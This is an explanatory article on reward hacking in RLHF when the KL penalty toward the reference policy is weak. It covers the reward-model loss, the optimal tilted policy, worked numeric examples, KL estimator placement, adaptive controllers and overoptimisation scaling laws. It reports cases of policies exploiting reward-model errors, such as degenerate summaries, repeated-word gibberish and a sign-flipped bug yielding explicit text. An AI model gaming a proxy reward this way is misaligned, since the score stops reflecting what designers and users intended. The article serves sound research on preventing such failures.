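# Reward hacking from weak regularisation toward the reference policy in reinforcement learning from human feedback

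## The reward model, the reference policy and the penalty that links them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People compare answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a numerical score. Training then changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Because the score is only an estimate of quality, training usually subtracts a penalty from it that grows as the language model moves away from its starting version. If the penalty is too weak, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

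*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an OpenAI experiment that deliberately over-optimised a reward model. The researchers trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using an early version of their reward model and penalties of different strengths. Paid labellers then compared the results with summaries written by the original posters. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model's scores kept rising while the labellers' ratings fell, and under the heaviest training the scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. A post about a landlord who would not mend a fridge was summarised as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", followed by a complaint and a misspelt plea for help. Summaries of posts about taking up gymnastics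 and about a password left on a work computer used nearly the same words, although the gist of each post was still just recognisable.

### From comparisons to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the basic pipeline into three steps: training a model that can follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the first model against the reward model.

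The first step is supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained language model only continues text, so it may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Developers train it on example prompts with good responses until it answers instead. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses actions. In RLHF, the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Developers then save a copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference policy, π_ref, which stays fixed for the rest of the run.

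Human labellers then read a prompt with two or more responses and pick the best. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried asking for marks out of ten, which in principle yield more information per label, but found that people could not make fine numerical distinctions consistently and that their marks drifted as training went on. Comparisons are noisy too. In the Reddit project, which gathered 64,832 of them, the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

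To turn choices into scores, developers usually take a copy of the fine-tuned model and add an output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y). They assume that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

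A gap of zero means an even chance. A gap of 1 means that people should pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people really made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

where y_w is the response the labeller chose, y_l the one they rejected, and E the average over the dataset. Only gaps enter the loss, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes nothing. A raw reward of 4 therefore has no meaning until someone fixes a zero; Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

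In the reinforcement learning step, the policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole response, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in the early work) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. The updated policy then generates new responses, and the process repeats. Humans read few of these responses. Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model on at most 60,000 human labels and used it to score 2 million responses.

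### The penalised objective

With the penalty included, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over prompts x from the training set and responses y from the policy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's. The penalty coefficient β sets the weight of the divergence relative to the reward. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, and weak regularisation means a small β. If every reward doubled, β would also have to double to have the same effect, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to a variance of 1 on the starting model's own samples, and on that scale used β = 0.1 for news articles and 0.03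 for Reddit posts.

For a given prompt the KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

with the sum running over all responses. The logarithm inside is the log-ratio: how much more probable a response has become under the policy than it was under the reference policy. KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses that the policy itself produces. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

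Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives ordinary response A 99% of the time and odd response B 1% of the time, and the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 3. If training moves the policy to an even split, the divergence is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01), which is −0.34 + 1.96, or about 1.61 nats. A policy that always answers B has a divergence of log(1/0.01), about 4.61 nats.

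| Share of B | KL (nats) | Average reward | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (reference policy) | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 2.00 | 0.39 | 1.84 |
| 100% | 4.61 | 3.00 | −1.61 | 2.54 |

At β = 1 either move makes the objective worse. At β = 0.1 both improve it, and answering B every time is the better of the two. Whether that is good news depends on whether B deserves its 3, and nothing in the objective can settle that. The price of B is also finite. A response that the reference policy would give one time in a million costs 13.8 nats to produce every time, which at β = 0.1 comes to less than 1.4 points of reward. (The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula, which the next section works from.)

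The order of the two distributions matters. For the even split, KL(π_ref ‖ π) is 0.64 nats, while KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 1.61. RLHF uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is easy to estimate during a run because it averages over the policy's own samples. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture to accompany the textbook, Lambert explains that one samples responses from the policy, computes the log-probability of each sampled token under both models, sums over the response and subtracts the reference model's total from the policy's.

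The summary of the landlord and his fridge came from a policy at a KL divergence of 250 nats. Summaries were limited to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the divergence was a little over 5 nats per token. At that level, the typical token was roughly 180 times more probable under the policy than under the reference policy. By contrast, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 to 10 nats over a 24-token continuation in their style experiments with human labels. Lambert's textbook describes much of RLHF research as a question of how to use a "KL budget", the amount of divergence allowed in a run.

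### Why the penalty exists

A reward model is trained on a limited set of responses, most of which resemble the reference policy's output. In the simplest setup, the reference policy generates all of them. As training moves the policy away from the reference, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data. In their critical survey *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) attribute the resulting errors to training a flexible function on very little feedback and relying on it to score everything else. One of the two reasons Stiennon and colleagues gave for their penalty is that it keeps the policy's outputs from becoming too different from those in the reward model's training data.

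Their reward model made errors even on summaries similar to its training data. They asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit made a summary shorter, the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A length bias of this size does modest harm on ordinary summaries. But optimisation reinforces whatever raises the score, and the further the policy can move from the reference policy, the more such biases it can exploit.

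Ziegler and colleagues showed what happens without a penalty. They trained a model to continue passages from novels, rewarding it with the score from a classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. The policy reached an average score of about +8.0, which corresponds to 99.97% certainty that the text is positive, but it continued all three of the passages they printed with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output only made the gibberish slightly more varied. The classifier was a stand-in for human judgement, so the experiment does not measure how badly a reward model fitted to human preferences would fare.

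Besides protecting the reward model, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single response and keeps text fluent and on topic. It also helps to preserve older abilities, since Lambert reports that forgetting closely tracks how far a model has drifted in KL divergence.

Doing these jobs does not make the policy good, as an accident in Ziegler and colleagues' project showed. A coding bug reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language while it was optimised for the lowest possible ratings. Because the labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned overnight to write fluent English that was always sexually explicit.

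Keeping the policy close to the reference is one way to deal with the reward model's unreliability on unfamiliar outputs. The other is to collect comparisons on the policy's new outputs and refit the reward model as training proceeds. The same team found that this mattered for summarisation but made little difference for the simpler style tasks.

### Where the penalty came from

The idea of penalising deviation from a reference policy is older than RLHF on language models. In the 2000s, control theorists studied agents that maximise reward while minimising deviation from some prior behaviour, and called this KL control. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it in *Sequence Tutor* to fine-tune pretrained sequence models that composed melodies and generated molecules as strings of characters. They trained a network on real data, froze a copy, and then maximised E[r]/c − KL(policy ‖ frozen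 copy), where the constant c corresponds to β.

The researchers did not trust their rewards, which were handwritten rules such as staying in key or forming a valid molecule. They wanted the frozen copy to supply what the rules left out. A comparison model trained only on the music rules ended up choosing notes that were close to random, as scored by the frozen copy. The molecule rewards had more obvious flaws. The researchers saw that the model could exploit them by writing the one-letter molecule "N" repeatedly, or a long chain of carbon atoms, which scored unrealistically well on one measure of drug-likeness. They added deductions by hand for strings that were too short or had too many carbons in a row.

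Jaques and colleagues extended the method to dialogue agents in 2019, using rewards drawn from people's reactions in conversation. In the same year, Ziegler and colleagues combined the penalty with OpenAI's large pretrained model GPT-2 and a reward model fitted to explicit human choices. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could finish at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β automatically during training. At each update, β rose by 2% if the measured KL was at least 20% above the target and fell by 2% if it was at least 20% below, with proportionally smaller changes for smaller deviations.

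The Reddit summarisation work kept the penalty, used the supervised model as the reference policy, and produced the full recipe's first strong result. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger with only supervised training. According to Lambert, practitioners have since moved from self-adjusting penalties back to a small fixed β, and many recipes for training models on problems with checkable answers use no penalty.

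### Proxy, true and gold reward

The proxy reward is the number that training maximises, which in RLHF is the reward model's score. The true reward is how good a response is by the designers' intent. It can't be measured directly, and human labellers are an imperfect guide to it. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers that copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers preferred these extracts to human-written summaries by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts and 84% to 16% on news. The researchers had hoped for real summaries, and they suspected that some labellers were checking for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. If so, the reward model had accurately learned a preference that didn't match the designers' intent. Holding the policy near the reference policy does little about that kind of error.

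Measuring how proxy and true reward diverge would take a great many human labels at every stage of a run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of quality and called its score the gold reward. They had this gold model label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the small models while tracking the gold reward. The gold reward takes very little compute, so researchers can plot it for a whole run, and most of the quantitative evidence about weak penalties relies on some version of this design. However, the gold model is also a network fitted to human choices, so the plot will not reveal faults that it shares with the small models, such as a bias toward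 long responses.

Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives nearly the same definition. Overoptimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through unintended behaviour that does not serve the true reward, although there are competing formal definitions in the literature. A run can contain some reward hacking without reaching overoptimisation. For example, Stiennon and colleagues' reward model overvalued length, and their final policies wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

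## How a small penalty lets reward errors take over

For each prompt, one policy maximises the penalised objective, and it has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert calls this policy the "reward-tilted reference" in a lecture. Since β divides the reward inside the exponential, a small β makes the probabilities very sensitive to differences in reward.

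### Deriving the optimal policy

Taking the logarithm of the formula and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Now put this expression for r into the objective of an arbitrary policy π. The terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is at most zero, because a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and training with the penalty amounts to reducing the policy's KL divergence from π*.

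Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z(x) and gives their odds:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / β)

In *GARDO*, a study of reward hacking in image generators, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to this ratio. If the reference policy produces two samples equally often, the optimal policy favours the one with the higher proxy reward, so the worse sample becomes more probable when the proxy ranks them wrongly. A smaller β makes this error larger. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, the odds of sampling it over a correctly scored response are too high by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

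### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. One is ordinary, one is good, and one is an exploit, meaning a response with high proxy reward and low true reward.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.899 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 3 | −2 |

The reward model scores the first two correctly and makes one serious mistake, on a response that the reference policy gives once in a thousand tries. At β = 0.5, the three products of reference probability and exponential factor are:

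- ordinary: 0.899 · e⁰ = 0.899
- good: 0.1 · e² = 0.739
- exploit: 0.001 · e⁶ = 0.403

They add up to Z = 2.041, and dividing by that gives probabilities of 0.440, 0.362 and 0.198. The average proxy reward is 0.362 · 1 + 0.198 · 3, or about 0.955. The average true reward is 0.362 · 1 − 0.198 · 2, or about −0.033. The KL divergence is the average proxy reward divided by β, minus log Z, which comes to 1.910 − 0.714 = 1.196 nats. The same steps for other coefficients give:

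| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.103 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.841 | 0.154 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.167 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 0.755 | 0.228 | 0.017 | 0.104 | 0.279 | 0.195 |
| 0.5 | 0.440 | 0.362 | 0.198 | 1.196 | 0.955 | −0.033 |
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.962 | 6.547 | 2.919 | −1.893 |

Weakening the penalty helps at first because probability shifts from the ordinary response to the good one while the exploit is still too rare to matter. True reward peaks at about 0.205, near β = 0.80. Below about β = 0.56, the optimal policy has lower true reward than the reference policy, although its proxy reward is several times higher.

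The exploit overtakes the good response when its higher reward outweighs its lower frequency. The reference policy gives the good response 100 times as often, and the exploit scores 2 points higher, so the two are equally likely when exp(2/β) = 100, at β = 2/ln 100 ≈ 0.43. In general, an exploit that is N times rarer and scores Δ points higher overtakes once β falls below Δ/ln N. Doubling the reward gap therefore doubles the threshold, but greater rarity lowers it only logarithmically. An exploit a thousand times rarer than this one would still take over at β ≈ 0.17.

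In general, as 1/β increases, the optimal policy's average proxy reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of proxy reward among its responses. A variance can't be negative, so proxy reward never falls. True reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the two rewards. This can be negative, so true reward can fall while proxy reward rises, which is why the two reward columns behave differently. Among the reference policy's responses, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.87, and anyone who checked the reward model on such a sample would be satisfied with it. Among the optimal policy's responses at β = 0.5, the correlation is −0.67. The reward model is the same, but the policy now produces the exploit often enough for one bad score to outweigh all the correct ones.

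The example shows that a reward model can be accurate on nearly everything the reference policy writes and still have a harmful optimum. It can't predict where quality will peak in practice, because a real prompt has far too many possible responses for a table like this, and nobody knows their true rewards. The next section covers the measured curves.

### Reward scale

The formula for π* depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β, so the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. In the example, if a developer keeps β = 1 but switches to a reward model with the same rankings and doubled scores, the optimal policy is the same as for β = 0.5 with the original scores, and true reward falls from 0.195 to −0.033.

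OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human ratings were best with a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. The best value in the three-response example is about 0.80, but the difference may be due only to the scale of the rewards.

How long developers train the reward model is one of several ordinary choices that change that scale. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a reward model that already ranks every training pair correctly can lower its loss further by multiplying all its scores by a constant greater than one. Extra training can therefore widen the gaps between scores, which weakens the penalty relative to the reward even when β is unchanged.

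Normalisation can also weaken the penalty. Many recent projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the penalty sits outside this calculation, as it does in the version that He and colleagues use, dividing the rewards by a standard deviation of σ has the same effect as multiplying the penalty coefficient β by σ. When the scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of about 0.1, the penalty has about a tenth of its nominal weight. Normalisation also magnifies these small differences in score, which may be mostly noise in the reward model.

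The formula also makes it possible to calculate the optimal policy for one β from the optimal policy for another. Halving β squares the exponential factor on every response. More generally, the optimum for β/λ can be found by raising each ratio π*/π_ref to the power λ, multiplying by π_ref, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses an approximate, token-by-token version of this relation to estimate how a model would behave under a different coefficient without retraining it. In the example, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives the exploit about 17 times as often as the reference policy does, and the good response 2.3 times as often. Applying the calculation with λ = 2 reproduces the row for β = 0.5. A 17-fold increase in a very rare response is easy to miss in a sample, but it indicates that a weaker penalty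 would make the exploit more common still.

### Moving the reference policy

Some training recipes periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. Each reset returns the measured divergence to zero, so the penalty no longer counts how far the policy has already moved. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out the effect of these resets when every round of training reaches its optimum. The first round multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r/β), and each later round multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds, the total factor is exp(k · r/β), the same as for a single run with a penalty coefficient of β/k.

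Four rounds at β = 1 would therefore take the three-response example to the bottom row of its table. The policy's divergence from the original reference policy would be 6.5 nats, but logs that recorded only the divergence from the latest reference policy would omit this and look harmless.

The equivalence concerns the optimum, and real runs can reach similar proxy rewards through different training paths. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, using a larger reward model's score as the gold reward. They compared β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps against β = 0.06 without resets. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were about the same, as the derivation predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. In a separate run, keeping the original reference policy and lowering β in stages worked better than a constant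 β but not as well as resets. They conclude that resets steer training toward regions where the reward model is more accurate, which is why some researchers use them as a remedy. The calculation is still useful for judging the strength of a penalty, because it shows that β alone understates how far a run with resets can move from the original reference policy.

### Training time

Training starts at the reference policy and moves gradually toward π*. If it stops early, the policy may remain close to the reference policy even when β is tiny.

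The relationship is exact in an idealised run where each response's log-ratio grows at a rate equal to its reward minus β times its current log-ratio, apart from a constant shared by all responses. An algorithm called natural policy gradient behaves this way in the limit of very small steps and exact averages. After time t, the log-ratio is r · (1 − e^(−βt))/β, again apart from a shared constant. This is the log-ratio of the optimal policy for a larger coefficient, β/(1 − e^(−βt)). A run at β = 0.25 would therefore pass through the rows for 2, 1 and 0.5 on its way to the bottom of the table, and its true reward would rise and then fall. Early in the run, the larger coefficient is close to 1/t whatever the value of β, so the penalty has hardly any influence and two runs with different penalties can look alike for a long time.

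Real training is noisier. Tang and Munos (2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*) simulated a choice among 100 options with random rewards, starting from the reference policy and estimating each update from a few samples. With the penalty implemented correctly, the policy's divergence from π* shrank, then levelled off above zero at a value that depended on the number of samples per update. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a policy's responses receive nearly equal penalised rewards, the gradient is close to zero, so a run can take a very long time to approach its optimum.

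Reward hacking also starts later when exploits are rare, because training can only reinforce responses that the policy has produced. In the three-response example, a run that samples four responses per update would produce its first exploit after about 250 updates, on average. A short trial run could end before then, so a coefficient that seemed safe in the trial could still fail in the full-length run.

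### Estimating the penalty from sampled tokens

Computing the KL divergence between two language models exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so training code estimates it from the policy's own samples. Practitioners call the three common methods k1, k2 and k3, after a blog post by John Schulman. The simplest, k1, adds up the log-ratios of the sampled tokens. In the formulas below, π and π_ref are a sampled token's probabilities under the policy and the reference policy.

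The even split in the previous section's two-response example shows how they differ. Its true divergence is 1.61 nats. A and B are here tokens rather than responses, with probabilities of 99% and 1% under the reference policy.

| Estimator | Formula | Value if A comes up | Value if B comes up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | log(π/π_ref) | −0.68 | 3.91 | 1.61 |
| k2 | ½ · [log(π/π_ref)]² | 0.23 | 7.65 | 3.94 |
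| k3 | π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref) | 0.30 | 2.93 | 1.61 |

The simplest estimator, k1, is right on average but noisy, and a single sample can be negative although the true divergence never is. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes this weakness as well known and derives a less noisy estimator with a matching gradient. In its experiments on controlling the sentiment of text, models trained with that gradient more often achieved the best available trade-off between reward and divergence. The k3 estimator adds a term to k1 that averages to zero, which usually reduces the noise and prevents negative values. The k2 estimator is accurate only when the two policies are close, and here it gives more than twice the true divergence.

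These averages are correct only if the policy being scored also generated the tokens. PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function warns that with tokens from any other source, the result is still a non-negative divergence but no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction. This matters in large training systems that keep updating the policy while an older copy is still generating responses.

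### Placing the penalty in the reward or in the loss

An accurate estimate of the divergence can still produce the wrong training signal, depending on how the code uses it. The code can subtract the estimate from the reward, as early RLHF work did, so that the reinforcement learning algorithm treats divergence as a bad score. Or it can add the estimate to the loss and use automatic differentiation to compute the gradient that reduces it. According to *SeRL* (2025), a paper on self-play training, GRPO puts k3 in the loss, while two simpler algorithms, RLOO and Reinforce++, put k1 in the reward.

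The two placements produce different gradients. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own samples, so changing the policy changes it in two ways: it alters the value of the estimate k on each sample, and it alters how often each sample comes up. The full gradient has a term for each:

∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π]

Differentiating the loss gives only the first term, and putting the penalty in the reward gives only the second. Whether one term is enough depends on the estimator.

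For k1, the first term is the average of ∇log π, which is zero because the policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the second term is the whole gradient. Putting k1 in the reward gives the intended penalty, but in the loss it adds noise and, on average, no penalty at any β. Tang and Munos show that k2 is a poor estimate of the divergence but gives the right gradient when differentiated. Putting k3 in the loss gives the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two policies swapped.

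That swap changes the optimum. Tang and Munos give the best policy under the swapped penalty as β · π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three responses at β = 1, the exploit's probability is 65%, compared with 1.7% under the intended penalty, and true reward is −1.25 instead of 0.195. Even at β = 2, the exploit's probability is 30%.

This happens because each divergence weights the log-ratios by the probabilities of its first policy. KL(π ‖ π_ref) uses the policy's own probabilities, so it heavily penalises a response that the policy gives often and the reference policy almost never gives. KL(π_ref ‖ π) uses the reference policy's probabilities, which give the exploit a weight of one in a thousand, so the penalty comes almost entirely from the other responses becoming less common. For moving to the policy with 65% exploits, the intended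 penalty is 3.85 nats and the swapped one is 1.05. Making the exploit still rarer under the reference policy would hardly change the swapped penalty.

This calculation treats a response as a single choice and assumes that training reaches the optimum. For long responses, a loss applied token by token leaves out each token's influence on later tokens, and therefore on the divergence they add. Tang and Munos correct this by penalising each token for the log-ratios of all the tokens from that point to the end of the response.

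Two papers tested how much these distinctions matter in practice. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, comparing k1 and k3 in both positions at coefficients from 0.05 to 1. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared k1, k2 and k3 in the loss for diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right.

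| Estimator and position | Average gradient for a single choice | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Intended penalty | Stable, with the best accuracy |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable; in the diffusion model, the policy drifted without constraint |
| k2 in the loss | Intended penalty | Stable in the diffusion model |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
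| k3 in the loss | Swapped penalty | Stable in the Qwen and Llama models; rare, extreme spikes derailed training in the diffusion model |

In the Qwen model, with β = 0.05, putting k1 in the reward gave an average relative gain over putting k3 in the loss of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions. In the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. The two projects' findings on k3 in the loss probably differ because Shah and colleagues applied it to single tokens, whereas the diffusion project applied it to whole sequences, where the ratio π_ref/π can become very large. If a response's log-probability is 10 nats lower under the policy than under the reference policy, the ratio is about 22,000.

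Tang and Munos found that the choice between k3 in the loss and the correct gradient mattered little as long as the policy stayed close to the reference. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, both gave almost the same reward at each level of divergence. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, a task that starts with a large divergence. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but k3 in the loss made little progress. Reward hacking from a weak penalty also happens at large divergences, so a mistaken implementation may appear to work when the penalty is least needed.

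None of these experiments used a reward model fitted to human preferences. In the mathematics tasks, a program checks the final answer, so the proxy reward is close to the true one. Consistent with this, Shah and colleagues found that lower penalty coefficients gave higher accuracy, and in a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training with no penalty did best. The results therefore show whether an implementation enforces its penalty, but not how much more reward hacking a faulty implementation would allow.

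To understand the penalty in a training configuration, a reader needs to know the value of β, the estimator, and whether the estimator is applied in the reward or the loss. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put the k1 estimator in the reward in three popular training libraries. Lambert reports that Open Instruct, another library, applies a fixed β of 0.05 directly in the loss.

### Letting a controller set the coefficient

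Instead of fixing β, a developer can fix a target divergence and let the self-adjusting penalty of Ziegler and colleagues find the coefficient. Lambert's lecture gives the update rule in two steps:

e = clip((KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_new = β_old · (1 + K · e), with K = 0.1

The limit of 0.2 on e and the value of K cap the change in β at 2% per update. At that rate, doubling or halving β takes about 35 updates. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used the same rule with K = 0.2, so β could change about twice as fast.

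A controller removes the problem of reward scale. If every reward doubles, the divergence rises, the controller raises β until it has also roughly doubled, and the policy ends up in the same place. However, the developer must now choose the target, and a loose target has the same effect as a weak penalty. In the three-response example, a target of 0.1 nats leads to β ≈ 1 and a true reward of about 0.195, while a target of 6.5 nats leads to β ≈ 0.25 and a true reward of about −1.9. No policy in that example can exceed 6.9 nats, so with a target of 10 the controller would keep cutting β by 2% per update for as long as the run lasted. The initial value of β doesn't affect where the run ends up, so a run that starts with a strong penalty and a loose target will still end up with a weak penalty.

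The rule also relaxes the penalty at the start of every run, because the divergence starts at zero and β falls at the maximum rate until the divergence reaches 80% of the target. If the policy then moves quickly, β may need dozens of updates to recover. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) compared PPO with and without an adaptive controller. The policy trained without the controller reached a high reward at a very large divergence. When the controller was used, the reward began to fall partway through training. The paper attributes this fall to the policy having moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward.

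More elaborate controllers are designed to react sooner. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, adjusts β according to the current error, the accumulated past error and the latest change in the error, a standard engineering method called PID control. It targets a divergence of 0.15 nats per token, within a range of 0.10 to 0.20, and keeps β between 0.001 and 100 so that the penalty never disappears. However, a per-token target doesn't limit the total divergence of a response. At 0.15 nats per token, a response of 100 tokens diverges by 15 nats and a response of 1,000 tokens by 150. If the reward model favours long answers, the policy can increase its total divergence just by writing more.

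A fixed coefficient is impractical in some methods because the scale of the reward is unknown from the start. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model on the changes that reinforcement learning made to a teacher model's token probabilities. Those changes correspond to the teacher's reward divided by the teacher's β, and the student's developers can't observe that reward. The method therefore adjusts the student's coefficient according to the sign of the training signal, without setting a target for the divergence.

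Developers may also set a hard limit on divergence in addition to using the controller. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) trained models to write in several styles at once, using an adaptive penalty with initial coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4. Some runs still drifted far from the original model, and the researchers discarded every run that finished with a divergence above 20. In their experience, larger values went together with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

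## What happens to quality as the policy moves away from the reference

To find out how much divergence is too much, researchers score policies at several distances from the reference policy with both the reward model used in training and a judge they trust more, then plot both scores against the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues made an early plot of this kind in 2020 for their over-optimised Reddit summaries, with human labellers as the trusted judge. The labellers' ratings peaked and then fell as the divergence grew.

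Each point on that plot required new human comparisons, and the plot covered only one reward model, so it couldn't show where the peak would be with a larger reward model or more data. Gao and colleagues could vary both because they used a gold model instead of human labellers.

### Two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues started from GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, and used a broad range of written instructions as prompts. The gold model labelled the 100,000 pairs by always marking the response it scored higher as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation. Afterwards they shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average was zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

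They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it still defines a policy, and the divergence of that policy has an exact formula. Let u be a response's proxy rank among everything the reference policy writes, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the reference policy u is uniform. The best of n draws has density n · u^(n−1), so its log-ratio is log n + (n − 1) · log u. The average of log u under that density is −1/n, which gives

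KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

if no two responses tie. For n = 1,000 the divergence is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. For n = 60,000 it is 11.00 − 1.00 = 10.00 nats, so sixty times as many samples add only about 4 nats.

With d = √KL, a simple curve fitted the gold reward for each method. The fitted constants, α and β in the paper, are written here as a and b because β already means the penalty coefficient. Their values differ between the two methods and between proxies.

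| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d · (a − b · d) | d · (a − b · log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| KL at the peak | a²/(4b²) | e^(2a/b − 2) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak KL | 7.4 times the peak KL |

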